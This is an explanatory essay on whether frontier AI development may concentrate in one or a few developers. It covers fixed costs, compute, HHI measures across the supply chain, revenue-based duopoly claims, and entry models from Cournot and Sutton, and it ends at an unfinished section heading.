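# How frontier AI could end up with one or a few developers without anyone intending it

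## The claim and the terms it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few organisations build them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, place OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI" at the leading edge. Since at least 2022, economists and lawyers have debated whether the industry will shrink to even fewer firms.

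The claim is that building a frontier model could become so expensive, so dependent on scarce chips and so restricted by safety and security rules that only one developer, or a handful, can keep doing it. This could happen without any firm or government planning it.

### How developers make and sell a model

A developer makes a model by training it. Thousands of specialised chips pass enormous amounts of text through a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and gradually change those numbers to improve the output. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. Published estimates of training costs tend to be too low because, as Korinek and Vipra point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*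 (2024), they usually cover the final training run but leave out the trial runs before it.

Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) that its GPT-4o model wrote, which Korinek and Vipra estimate was close to cost. The total cost of inference grows with every request, while the cost of training the model stays the same however many people use it.

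After training, a model's weights are a file. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and modify them without paying the developer for each use. Meta did this with its Llama models. It earned its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra add that releasing the weights was the only way for a latecomer with a weaker model to become relevant. Open weights matter to the argument about concentration because anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training.

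### The argument in seven premises

1. The fixed cost of developing a frontier model is large relative to the market that has to pay for it.
2. Compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that training and inference use) is scarce, and few companies hold it.
3. Followers cannot erode the leaders' advantage, either by imitating them cheaply or by publishing open weights.
4. The cost of complying with safety rules weighs more on entrants than on established developers.
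5. National-security restrictions favour established developers.
6. These pressures compound, so that each makes the others harder to overcome.
7. None of this requires anyone to intend it.

If all seven hold, frontier AI ends up with one developer or very few. Each of them has critics.

Korinek and Vipra argue that as the fixed investment required rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. They add that the market is growing too, and that nobody knows which will grow faster. Goldstein and Salib think fixed costs are small relative to demand. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion to train GPT-5 with forecasts of more than $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. They concede that frontier developers lose money, and attribute the losses to research and growth. But research is itself a fixed cost of staying at the frontier, so their comparison understates fixed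 costs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that experiments take most of the compute spending at AI laboratories.

On compute, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that high fixed costs favour firms able to reserve scarce capacity years ahead. This can be true even if there is plenty of spare capacity elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top labs do not yet use most of the world's AI chips, though they may take a much larger share within a few years.

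The argument depends most on the premise about followers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which is much more capable than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. As Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, that figure leaves out the research behind the model. If rivals can keep catching up this cheaply, a leader's spending gives it a few months of advantage, and high costs alone will not keep others out of the market. Otherwise, the first three premises could leave only a few developers in the field, even if the law plays no part.

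The legal premises are weaker, at least as general statements. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that compliance costs can reinforce concentration, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief that safety oversight is prohibitively costly. Security restrictions have so far affected the leading developers as well. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 model, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A comment on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that month explained that such delays hurt developers because they recoup much of their training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and every week of delay shortens that period.

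*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a compounding loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money pays for the next round of compute. Korinek and Vipra add a second loop, in which a laboratory with a better model in-house can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one.

### Monopoly, duopoly and oligopoly

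A monopoly is a market with one seller, a duopoly has two, and an oligopoly has a few, each large enough for its decisions to affect the others. A legal monopoly rests on an exclusive right, such as a patent that lets an inventor keep imitators out for a number of years. In a de facto monopoly, one firm controls the market in practice, although the law allows others to compete. The claim about frontier AI concerns de facto control. It often appears with the term "natural monopoly", a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could.

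"One developer or a handful" covers very different outcomes, and evidence that a handful will dominate is not evidence that one will. The count also changes quickly. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that five major American companies were "vigorously competing" on frontier models, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. By September 2026 he was telling the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in a post that their two companies had a duopoly "by any reasonable metric", citing market share, revenue growth and model capability. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes that post with approval and also calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. Both descriptions can be true because two firms can compete hard on price and quality, so the number of sellers alone does not determine how much power they have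 over buyers.

### Where the frontier begins

A regulator or an economist can define "frontier" by training compute, revenue, or how many months a model trails the best one. The definition they choose largely determines whether the claim looks true.

Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer knows it before release. But Korinek and Vipra report that leading laboratories have increased the compute used to train their top models about 4.1-fold a year for fifteen years. At that rate, the largest training run grows about 69-fold in three years. A threshold fixed in law would then cover more developers every year, including some far behind the leaders, so the market would seem to open up. If the threshold instead rises with the largest run, the group stays small more or less by definition.

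Revenue comes closer to measuring power over customers, which is what competition authorities care about, but it misses models that developers give away. Llama brought in no sales revenue, so market share figures based on spending left it out even while it ranked among the ten best providers. Revenue also lags behind ability. For example, xAI reached the top three on a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding.

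Measuring the frontier by months behind the leader gives the most changeable answer. Korinek and Vipra's figures for a single week in November 2024 put one, four or sixteen developers at the frontier, depending on the cutoff. OpenAI alone had the top-ranked model. The top four developers were so close that users comparing answers could expect to prefer OpenAI's model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, which was then twenty months old. A Mozilla report of September 2026, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put the gap between leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months.

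The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a manuscript of their paper for the journal *Economic Policy*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) expected "quite intense" competition behind the frontier. Goldstein and Salib accept that only a few firms work at the frontier, and hold that those firms can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. They disagree about whether that small set of tasks matters enough to be a market of its own. A business that wants help drafting letters can wait six months for an open-weight model that can do it, but a business defending its network against attackers who have the newest model perhaps cannot wait.

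### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

Economists have never agreed on what a barrier to entry is. In 1956, Joe Bain defined it as an advantage that firms already in an industry have over potential entrants. He measured it by how far those firms can persistently keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new competitors. George Stigler objected in 1968, defining a barrier as a cost of production that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear but firms already in it do not. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, show how this disagreement confused American courts. In 1984, one court treated the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier in a case against AT&T. Two years later, another applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in insurance.

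Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer must pay $1 billion for training. A lone seller would take in $1.8 billion above its running costs, for a profit of $0.8 billion after training. Two competing sellers would take in only $0.8 billion each, so a newcomer would lose $0.2 billion and has no reason to enter. This is a barrier to entry on Bain's definition, because the incumbent's high profit persists without attracting a competitor, but not on Stigler's, because the incumbent also paid $1 billion for training.

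Those who side with Stigler have an answer to the problem this profit poses, which Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, credits to Harold Demsetz. If a rival can bid for the customers on equal terms, the bidding drives the profit down even where only one firm ends up serving them. With AI, this would require customers willing to commit to a model that does not exist yet.

Unlike the cost of building a railway, the cost of developing frontier AI recurs, which helps Stigler's case. According to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Incumbents therefore have to pay for the next generation, just as entrants do. Risk still keeps entrants out. Money spent on a failed training run is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover by leaving the market. McAfee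 and Mialon reason that large sunk costs and uncertainty, neither of which is a barrier by itself, together give a firm good reason to wait. They propose the term "antitrust barrier" for a cost that delays entry and thereby harms the public, whether or not incumbents once paid it too.

Suppose a government requires a licence from every new frontier developer but exempts the existing ones. This is a barrier under Stigler's definition. Under Bain's, it is not a barrier if the exempt firms undercut one another until prices fall to the competitive level, even though nobody can enter. Centro Competencia, a competition-law centre, relays this criticism. Stigler's definition has a similar problem, which his own example shows. A government allows 100 firms in an industry and sells the 100 licences on an open market. Every firm pays the going price, so no firm has a cost advantage and there is no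 barrier under his definition, yet a 101st firm cannot operate. Carlton remarks that refusing to call this a barrier mangles the English language.

Most proposed safety rules for frontier AI resemble the training bill more than the newcomers' licence, since they would require the same audits and tests of every developer above some threshold. By Stigler's definition, such rules are not a barrier to entry, even if the audits took a tenth of an entrant's budget and a thousandth of an incumbent's. Anyone who calls these compliance costs a barrier is therefore using the word in Bain's sense, or in McAfee and Mialon's. A rule that exempts existing developers would be a barrier in Stigler's sense too.

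### A result that nobody chose

A village has a small grocer, and there is a cheaper supermarket ten miles away. Each household starts doing its weekly shopping at the supermarket but still relies on the grocer for milk and for days when snow closes the road. The grocer can't survive on those sales, so it shuts, and the villagers now have one place to buy food. No household wanted this, and some would have paid a little extra to prevent it, but no single household could have saved the shop by doing its own shopping there.

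The argument about AI works the same way. A developer reserves chips early to avoid running short, and its customers pick the best model available. Legislators require tests to prevent accidents, and security officials restrict access to guard against an adversary. None of these reasons concerns the number of developers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a formal version in which the production technology itself, and not only anticompetitive behaviour, can lead to monopoly. The result depends on a loop in which use of a model yields data that improves it, and the paper predicts that newer training methods will strengthen this loop. Goldstein and Salib expect the opposite, arguing that progress now comes from practice environments that engineers build, so a large user base matters less.

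An outcome can be foreseen without being intended. A government that carries on after people have warned of it has at least accepted the risk.

### Who holds the claim and who rejects it

The premises come from several sources. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly, and he and Ganesh Sitaraman later argued for regulation. Korinek and Vipra are more cautious. They found fierce competition in 2024 but saw forces that could end it. Politicians and executives express the worry more loosely. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available AI in July 2026 as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments.

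Goldstein and Salib make the fullest case against the claim. Schneier on Security agrees with them about the economics, describing the best models as near-commodities with free competitors a few months behind. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain, finds that models are its least concentrated layer and that the market power lies further up, in chips and materials. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sets out four possible markets without predicting which will emerge. They differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one, and in only one would today's leading laboratories earn the oligopoly profits that their valuations depend on.

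Other critics agree that the field is narrowing but reject the claim that no one intends it. Sacks suspects the two leading developers of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping the rules in their own favour. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise argues that the regulation Anthropic's chief executive wants would strangle new companies and create a cartel.

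## How concentrated frontier AI is now

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. Four firms with shares of 45, 40, 10 and 5% give 2,025 + 1,600 + 100 + 25, or 3,750. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the two leaders in this example contribute 3,625 of the 3,750 points. The index is 10,000 for a single seller and close to zero for a market of many tiny sellers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 2.7 in the four-firm example. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

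### The index along the supply chain

*Artificial Intelligence*, Piyush Akimitsu's 2026 supply-chain study, applies this index to each stage of making and running a model. Its figures are the latest he could find in July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one provider) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
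| Chip-design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Buyers have few or no substitutes for three of the inputs used to make AI chips. The first is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the chip, which only three firms make. The second is advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one working unit. The third is the lithography machines that print the circuits, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced ones.

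Akimitsu grades the quality of each score, from "measured" down to "proxy". His cloud figure, for example, uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity. Where a source groups small firms together, he leaves them out of the sum of squares, so every score is a minimum. The packaging score of 8,100 comes entirely from TSMC's 90% share, and one rival holding the other 10% would raise it to 8,200. The table has no row for AI accelerators, the chips used for training, because he found only the leader's share, about 86%, which gives almost 7,400 when squared.

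He also gives a much lower figure for models, about 490. It is based on the number of models each developer released in 2025, using Epoch AI's database, which lists 164 "frontier" models for that year. A developer with six minor releases counts for six times as much as one with a single flagship that millions of people use, so the figure is a poor measure of how customers are divided among developers.

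The same releases look far more concentrated when grouped by country. The country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 value is based on only 23 models. The 2025 figures are more reliable: Chinese organisations released 48% of that year's models and American ones 41%, which gives an index of about 4,000.

### What the usage figure leaves out

The 1,149 for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to models from many companies. Akimitsu retrieved its shares on 20 July 2026 and describes them as a snapshot of a single platform. The shares leave out everyone who uses a chatbot directly, and every company that buys from a developer or through a cloud provider. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had about 100 million paying users in the third quarter. They made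 up 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users in total. People who sign up for a routing service also tend to want to move between models, so their usage is probably more spread out than other customers' usage.

OpenRouter counts tokens regardless of price. In November 2026, Alibaba charged $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, while Anthropic charged $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The same number of output tokens therefore brings Anthropic almost nine times as much money but counts equally in the index.

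A bigger problem is that at least about two thirds of the usage behind the 1,149 went to models below the frontier. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter usage in July, but Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The figure reasonably describes the market for useful AI models among one group of buyers, but Akimitsu overstates it by calling it "frontier-model usage".

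### Revenue and the claim of a duopoly

The market looks very different when measured by revenue. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If these two were the whole market, the index would be about 5,300.

They are not the whole market, and Google is the most important omission. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, points out that Google bundles much of its business AI into Workspace and Google Cloud, so it does not appear as separate model sales. Still, the missing revenue would have to be very large to change the conclusion. The index would fall to 1,800 only if all other developers together had earned about $19.5 billion in the quarter and none of them was big enough to add much to the index itself. If Google earned as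 much as Anthropic and there were no other developers, the index would be about 3,500.

Narrower measures also show high concentration. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports an analysis in which Anthropic and OpenAI had 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google. The index for this group is at least 3,960, however the two companies split that 89%. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on connecting their software to language models. That share alone adds 3,025 points to the index for that market.

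Revenue figures are also hard to compare. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, the provider keeps part of the price. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, which makes it look larger relative to companies that report only what they keep. Annualised figures are even less precise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue projected over a year) at $81 billion in late November and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. But OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion works out at $40 billion a year, so either its sales jumped after September or the $70 billion figure includes something else.

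The sales figures give good support to David Sacks's claim of a duopoly, but commentators disagree about which two firms it consists of. On 26 November, Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google, reasoning that OpenAI's losses will make it hard for the company to raise money on good terms. His argument is a forecast about who can keep paying for better models, not a description of current sales, in which OpenAI is plainly one of the leaders.

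### Which models belong in the market

Akimitsu says a concentration figure is informative if the market's boundary falls where substitution becomes hard, and misleading if the boundary is too broad. He applies this rule to lithography, where chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's machines, but not to AI models, where it matters just as much.

American antitrust agencies have a practical test for defining a market in merger cases. They imagine that one company controls all the products in a proposed market and ask whether it would profit from a small price rise, usually 5%. If too many customers would switch to a product outside the market for the rise to be profitable, the market is too narrow and the agency adds that product.

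For routine work such as sorting invoices, the test probably gives a broad market that includes open-weight models, even though they trail the leaders by a few months. An index near Akimitsu's is plausible for that market.

About three companies sell models that can do the most demanding work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, and in late November the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on it at about 174, according to Parekh. Google was close on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead with 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at maximum effort, and that the top models tie at 62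 one setting lower. Sacks based his case for a duopoly partly on model capability, but he wrote two months before Google released Carbon.

Defining the market as the single best model makes sense only for tasks that the second-best model cannot do. For other tasks it is a mistake, because a market defined that way always has one seller, however close the second-best model is.

Developers sell some models only to certain customers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable but with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations that pass its checks or use its security product. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A company that fails these checks cannot buy the model, and market shares do not reflect this restriction.

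The best model may not be on sale. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well each of the company's models predicts the next piece of text. Parekh reads the score of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best one OpenAI sells, as about 0.76 and that of an unreleased model as about 0.73, where lower is better. Pachocki cautioned that each laboratory measures this on its own data, so scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI has a better model than the ones it sells, but not whether it is ahead of Anthropic or Google. Sacks admitted the same difficulty in his post, quoted by Townhall: "I don’t see what you see in the lab."

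The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures concentration using market shares, so nobody can calculate it for unreleased models, which have no sales. Those models may still give a developer a head start on its next model.

### How often the lead changes

An index from a single date doesn't show whether the same firm stays on top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. After that, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, according to an Epoch count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4, at just over three months.

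The count is of models, so it rises even when a developer overtakes its own model. Epoch AI's table of record-holders shows Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro taking the lead from o1 on 31 March 2025 and losing it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. The next record-holder was o3-pro, also from OpenAI, which added a change of lead although the leading company stayed the same. Globaia, which publishes charts of Epoch's data, counts only changes between laboratories and finds 12, over a longer period that starts with GPT-4.

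That is still rapid turnover, and it limits how long a developer can charge extra for having the best model. It is weaker evidence that new companies can reach the frontier, because three companies alternating in the lead could produce the same count as a series of new entrants.

The lead in revenue has changed hands more slowly. In August 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at $13 billion a year, while Anthropic had taken in $787 million in the second quarter, or about $3 billion a year. By August 2026, OpenAI's annual rate had passed $40 billion and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). The same two companies still had most of the sales.

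### From market share to market power

A high index does not establish market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Suppose four equal firms sell a product for $10, which gives an index of 2,500. One of them finds a cheaper way to make it, cuts its price to $7 and ends up with 70% of the market, leaving 10% for each of the others. The index more than doubles to 5,200, but most customers pay less.

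This is why the economist Carl Shapiro, whose warning Akimitsu repeats, says that what matters is why concentration rose. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton likewise object to inferring market power directly from market shares, and want each industry studied individually. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that tracks market power, entry, innovation, changes in rank, switching and access to key inputs. The weights on these measures would vary between technologies and over time.

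Prices for frontier models are falling. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, also a cut of 20%. Identical prices can mean that rivals are matching each other's cuts, or that they have an unspoken understanding not to go lower. Competition seems the better explanation here, since both companies were cutting prices, Google's list price for Carbon was half theirs, and Jin reports that OpenAI lowered its prices to win market share.

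List prices are an imperfect guide to cost because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. OpenAI claims that Astra beat Fable on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. But OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Profits do not look like those of a monopoly either. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of 8% of revenue in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), but lost $567 million in the third.

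But operating losses include the cost of developing the next model, so a firm can have power over its prices and still lose money. Gross margin, which subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers, is a better measure of that power. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's at about 44% for the second quarter, before the company published its accounts. On that estimate, customers pay around 1.8 times what it costs to serve them. A firm with high fixed costs has to charge a markup to survive, so this does not prove monopoly. Stronger evidence would be several years of high profits after development costs, with no successful new competitors.

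There is little evidence on how readily customers switch between developers. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier, including those who have since left and spend nothing, now spend about $900. That could reflect satisfaction, difficulty in leaving, or how fast businesses are adopting AI. Customers do seem to respond to quality. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew only 45% in the third. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, though it also notes claims that demand is seasonal. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models.

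## Why high fixed costs leave room for few developers

A market can have few sellers because one supplier could serve it for less than several could, or because only a few sellers can earn back the cost of entering. People who call AI a natural monopoly sometimes mean one of these explanations but give evidence for the other.

### When a single supplier is cheapest

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can produce its total output at a lower cost than two firms could, however they split it. If C(Q) is the lowest cost at which a firm can produce a quantity Q, this means that C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2) for every way of splitting Q into Q1 and Q2. Costs with this property are called subadditive.

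If a model costs F to develop and c to answer each request, one developer answering all Q requests spends F + cQ. Two developers sharing the same requests spend 2F + cQ in total, because each has to train its own model. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) applied this reasoning to machine learning in general. The average computing cost of an answer keeps falling as the number of requests grows, and he concluded that machine learning applications seem "computationally subadditive".

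A high fixed cost does not by itself mean there is room for only a few developers. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that makes ping-pong balls. If one factory can supply the whole world, a second is a waste. If it reaches capacity while customers still want more balls, someone has to build another, and a new firm may do that more cheaply than the first. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and cheap extra output, but they turned out not to be natural monopolies.

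The factory is an imperfect comparison for AI because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its trained model to new data centres without training it again. If every customer wanted the same model, Narechania's argument would hold unless running costs rose steeply as the developer grew.

The better objection is that customers do not all want the same model. Goldstein and Salib suggest that Claude may be better at writing code, while ChatGPT sometimes solves mathematics problems that Claude cannot. A single developer would then serve some customers worse, even if it spent less in total than several developers would.

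McNish (2026) criticizes strict definitions for turning natural monopoly into a "unicorn" that economists can describe but nobody finds in the real world, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate. Narechania concedes that developing software costs little compared with building a power plant and a grid, so competition between software firms wastes less than competition between power companies. Several firms can survive in a natural monopoly if each can recover its fixed cost.

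### How many developers can recover their costs

In a simple model of how many developers the market can support, customers spend a total of S a year on AI, whatever the price. There are n identical developers, and each decides how much to produce, at a running cost of c per unit and a fixed cost of F a year. The price then settles at the level where everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

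If total output is Q, the price is S/Q. A developer that produces q takes in Sq/Q and pays cq in running costs. Producing more brings it extra sales but lowers the price of everything it already sells, so it stops expanding when

S/Q − Sq/Q² = c.

Since the developers are identical, q is Q/n, and the condition becomes price × (1 − 1/n) = c. Running costs therefore take up all of the price except a share of 1/n. Each developer has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it, which leaves S/n² to pay its fixed cost. Newcomers stop entering when S/n² has fallen to F, so

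n = √(S/F), rounded down to a whole number.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the same formula, which they take from the economist John Sutton. With S at $100 billion, it produces these results:

| Fixed cost per developer | Developers | Price relative to running cost | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 1.11 times | 1,000 |
| $4 billion | 5 | 1.25 times | 2,000 |
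| $11 billion | 3 | 1.5 times | 3,333 |
| $25 billion | 2 | 2 times | 5,000 |

Only one developer remains if F exceeds $25 billion, a quarter of total customer spending, but the market becomes highly concentrated at a much lower F. A market of equal-sized firms needs at least six to keep the index below 1,800, and it can support six only if F is less than 3% of customer spending.

The number of developers grows with the square root of spending because each entrant takes some of the existing firms' customers and lowers the price they can charge the rest. Four times the spending therefore supports only twice as many developers.

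The model also shows that a market can have few developers without being profitable. With five developers and F at $4 billion, running costs of $80 billion and fixed costs of $20 billion use up the whole $100 billion. OpenAI's losses therefore don't show that the market has room for more developers. A single developer would have spent $4 billion on training instead of $20 billion, but it would have had no competitor to hold its price down.

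### What the formula assumes

Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, explains that models of this kind assume all firms use the best available technology, none runs out of capacity, and they decide whether to enter before they start competing. He defends the first assumption as a long-run approximation, because advantages such as patents and private know-how tend to disappear. The assumption that total spending never changes is less important. In a version where customers buy less as the price rises, Polo finds that each firm's profit before fixed costs is proportional to S/(n + 1)², so the number of firms the market can support still grows roughly with the square root of market size.

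The number of developers that can survive depends strongly on how hard they compete on price. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut one another until the price equals the running cost. At that price, two firms would recover none of their fixed costs, so only one could last. A price war between AI developers is good evidence that none of them is a monopolist today, but it makes it harder for all of them to stay in the market.

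Differences between products weaken price competition. Polo's model measures how interchangeable products are, from 0 (unrelated) to almost 1 (near-identical). With two firms, raising that measure from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts each firm's profit before fixed costs by about 70%. Several AI developers are therefore more likely to survive if customers see real differences between their models, though those differences also let the developers charge more.

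This is awkward for Goldstein and Salib, who want both low prices and several developers. They sketch a possible world in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition has pushed prices down to little more than the cost of energy and computing, so each company keeps only about 1% of its revenue as profit. They don't say who would pay for research. If the companies had to fund it from their profits, each would have $100 billion a year. That may be plenty, or far too little if the cost of training has kept rising.

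Actual developers also enter one after another. An incumbent can sign exclusive contracts or reserve supplies before a rival arrives, and Polo assigns such tactics to a separate class of models. Capacity is limited too, so a developer with full data centres has little reason to lower its price, but a newcomer without chips cannot enter. Any fixed cost of complying with safety rules adds to F. Investors fund developers based on the customer spending they expect in later years, so for a while more developers can operate than this year's customers could support.

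### When the fixed cost grows with the market

Under the formula, if F stays the same while S grows a hundredfold, the market can hold ten times as many developers.

Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why this often doesn't happen. Some entry costs depend only on technology, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend. For example, they spend money they can't recover on advertising or research to make their product more attractive than their rivals'. In a larger market, a better product wins more customers, so every firm spends more. The fixed cost F then rises with market size S, and the number of firms stops growing. If F is always a ninth of S, for example, the market holds three firms at any size.

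Ford and Stern work through Sutton's model with invented numbers. Customers choose the product with the highest ratio of quality to price. While the market is small, firms spend only the minimum needed to enter, and new firms enter as it grows. Once the market has room for just over three firms, they start to spend on quality, and the number of firms slowly falls as the market grows further. A market ten times the size at which this spending starts would hold ten firms if the entry cost stayed constant, but it holds fewer than three with the spending on quality in Ford and Stern's equations.

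How many firms remain depends on how quickly quality becomes expensive. In Ford and Stern's example, doubling it takes about four times the spending once the sums are large. Write that multiple as 2 to the power k, so that k is 2 here. It follows from their equations that in a very large market the number of firms settles where

(n − 1)² = kn/2.

When k is 2, n is about 2.6. If doubling quality took a thousand times the spending, k would be about 10 and n almost 7. Steeply rising costs leave room for more firms because outspending a rival then brings little reward.

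For AI, the result depends on what counts as quality. Goldstein and Salib point out that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing, which would put k near 10 or higher. But quality in Sutton's model means what customers are willing to pay for, and a small improvement in performance can be worth a lot to them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* makes this distinction and assumes that each addition to computing and data improves technical scores less than the last but raises economic value more. On that assumption, k is low and few developers survive. Nobody has measured k for AI, so the theory supports a small number of developers but can't establish whether that number is two or seven.

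Customers may still gain from a more concentrated market. In Ford and Stern's simulation, price rises as firms drop out, but quality rises faster, so buyers get more for their money.

Most of the evidence for Sutton's theory comes from ordinary consumer goods. His book covers twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, confirmed most of his predictions. They found that the lowest level of concentration was higher in markets where firms choose their sunk costs, and that it fell more slowly there as markets grew. Senyuta and Zigic note that research to raise quality or cut costs can have the same effect as advertising, and extend the theory to research that leaks to competitors. Their extension is relevant to AI because followers learn from the leaders. Sheldon, in *The Biotechnology Sector*, thinks the theory may explain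 biotechnology, but warns against reading much into any correlation between research spending and concentration there.

### Whether AI budgets follow the market

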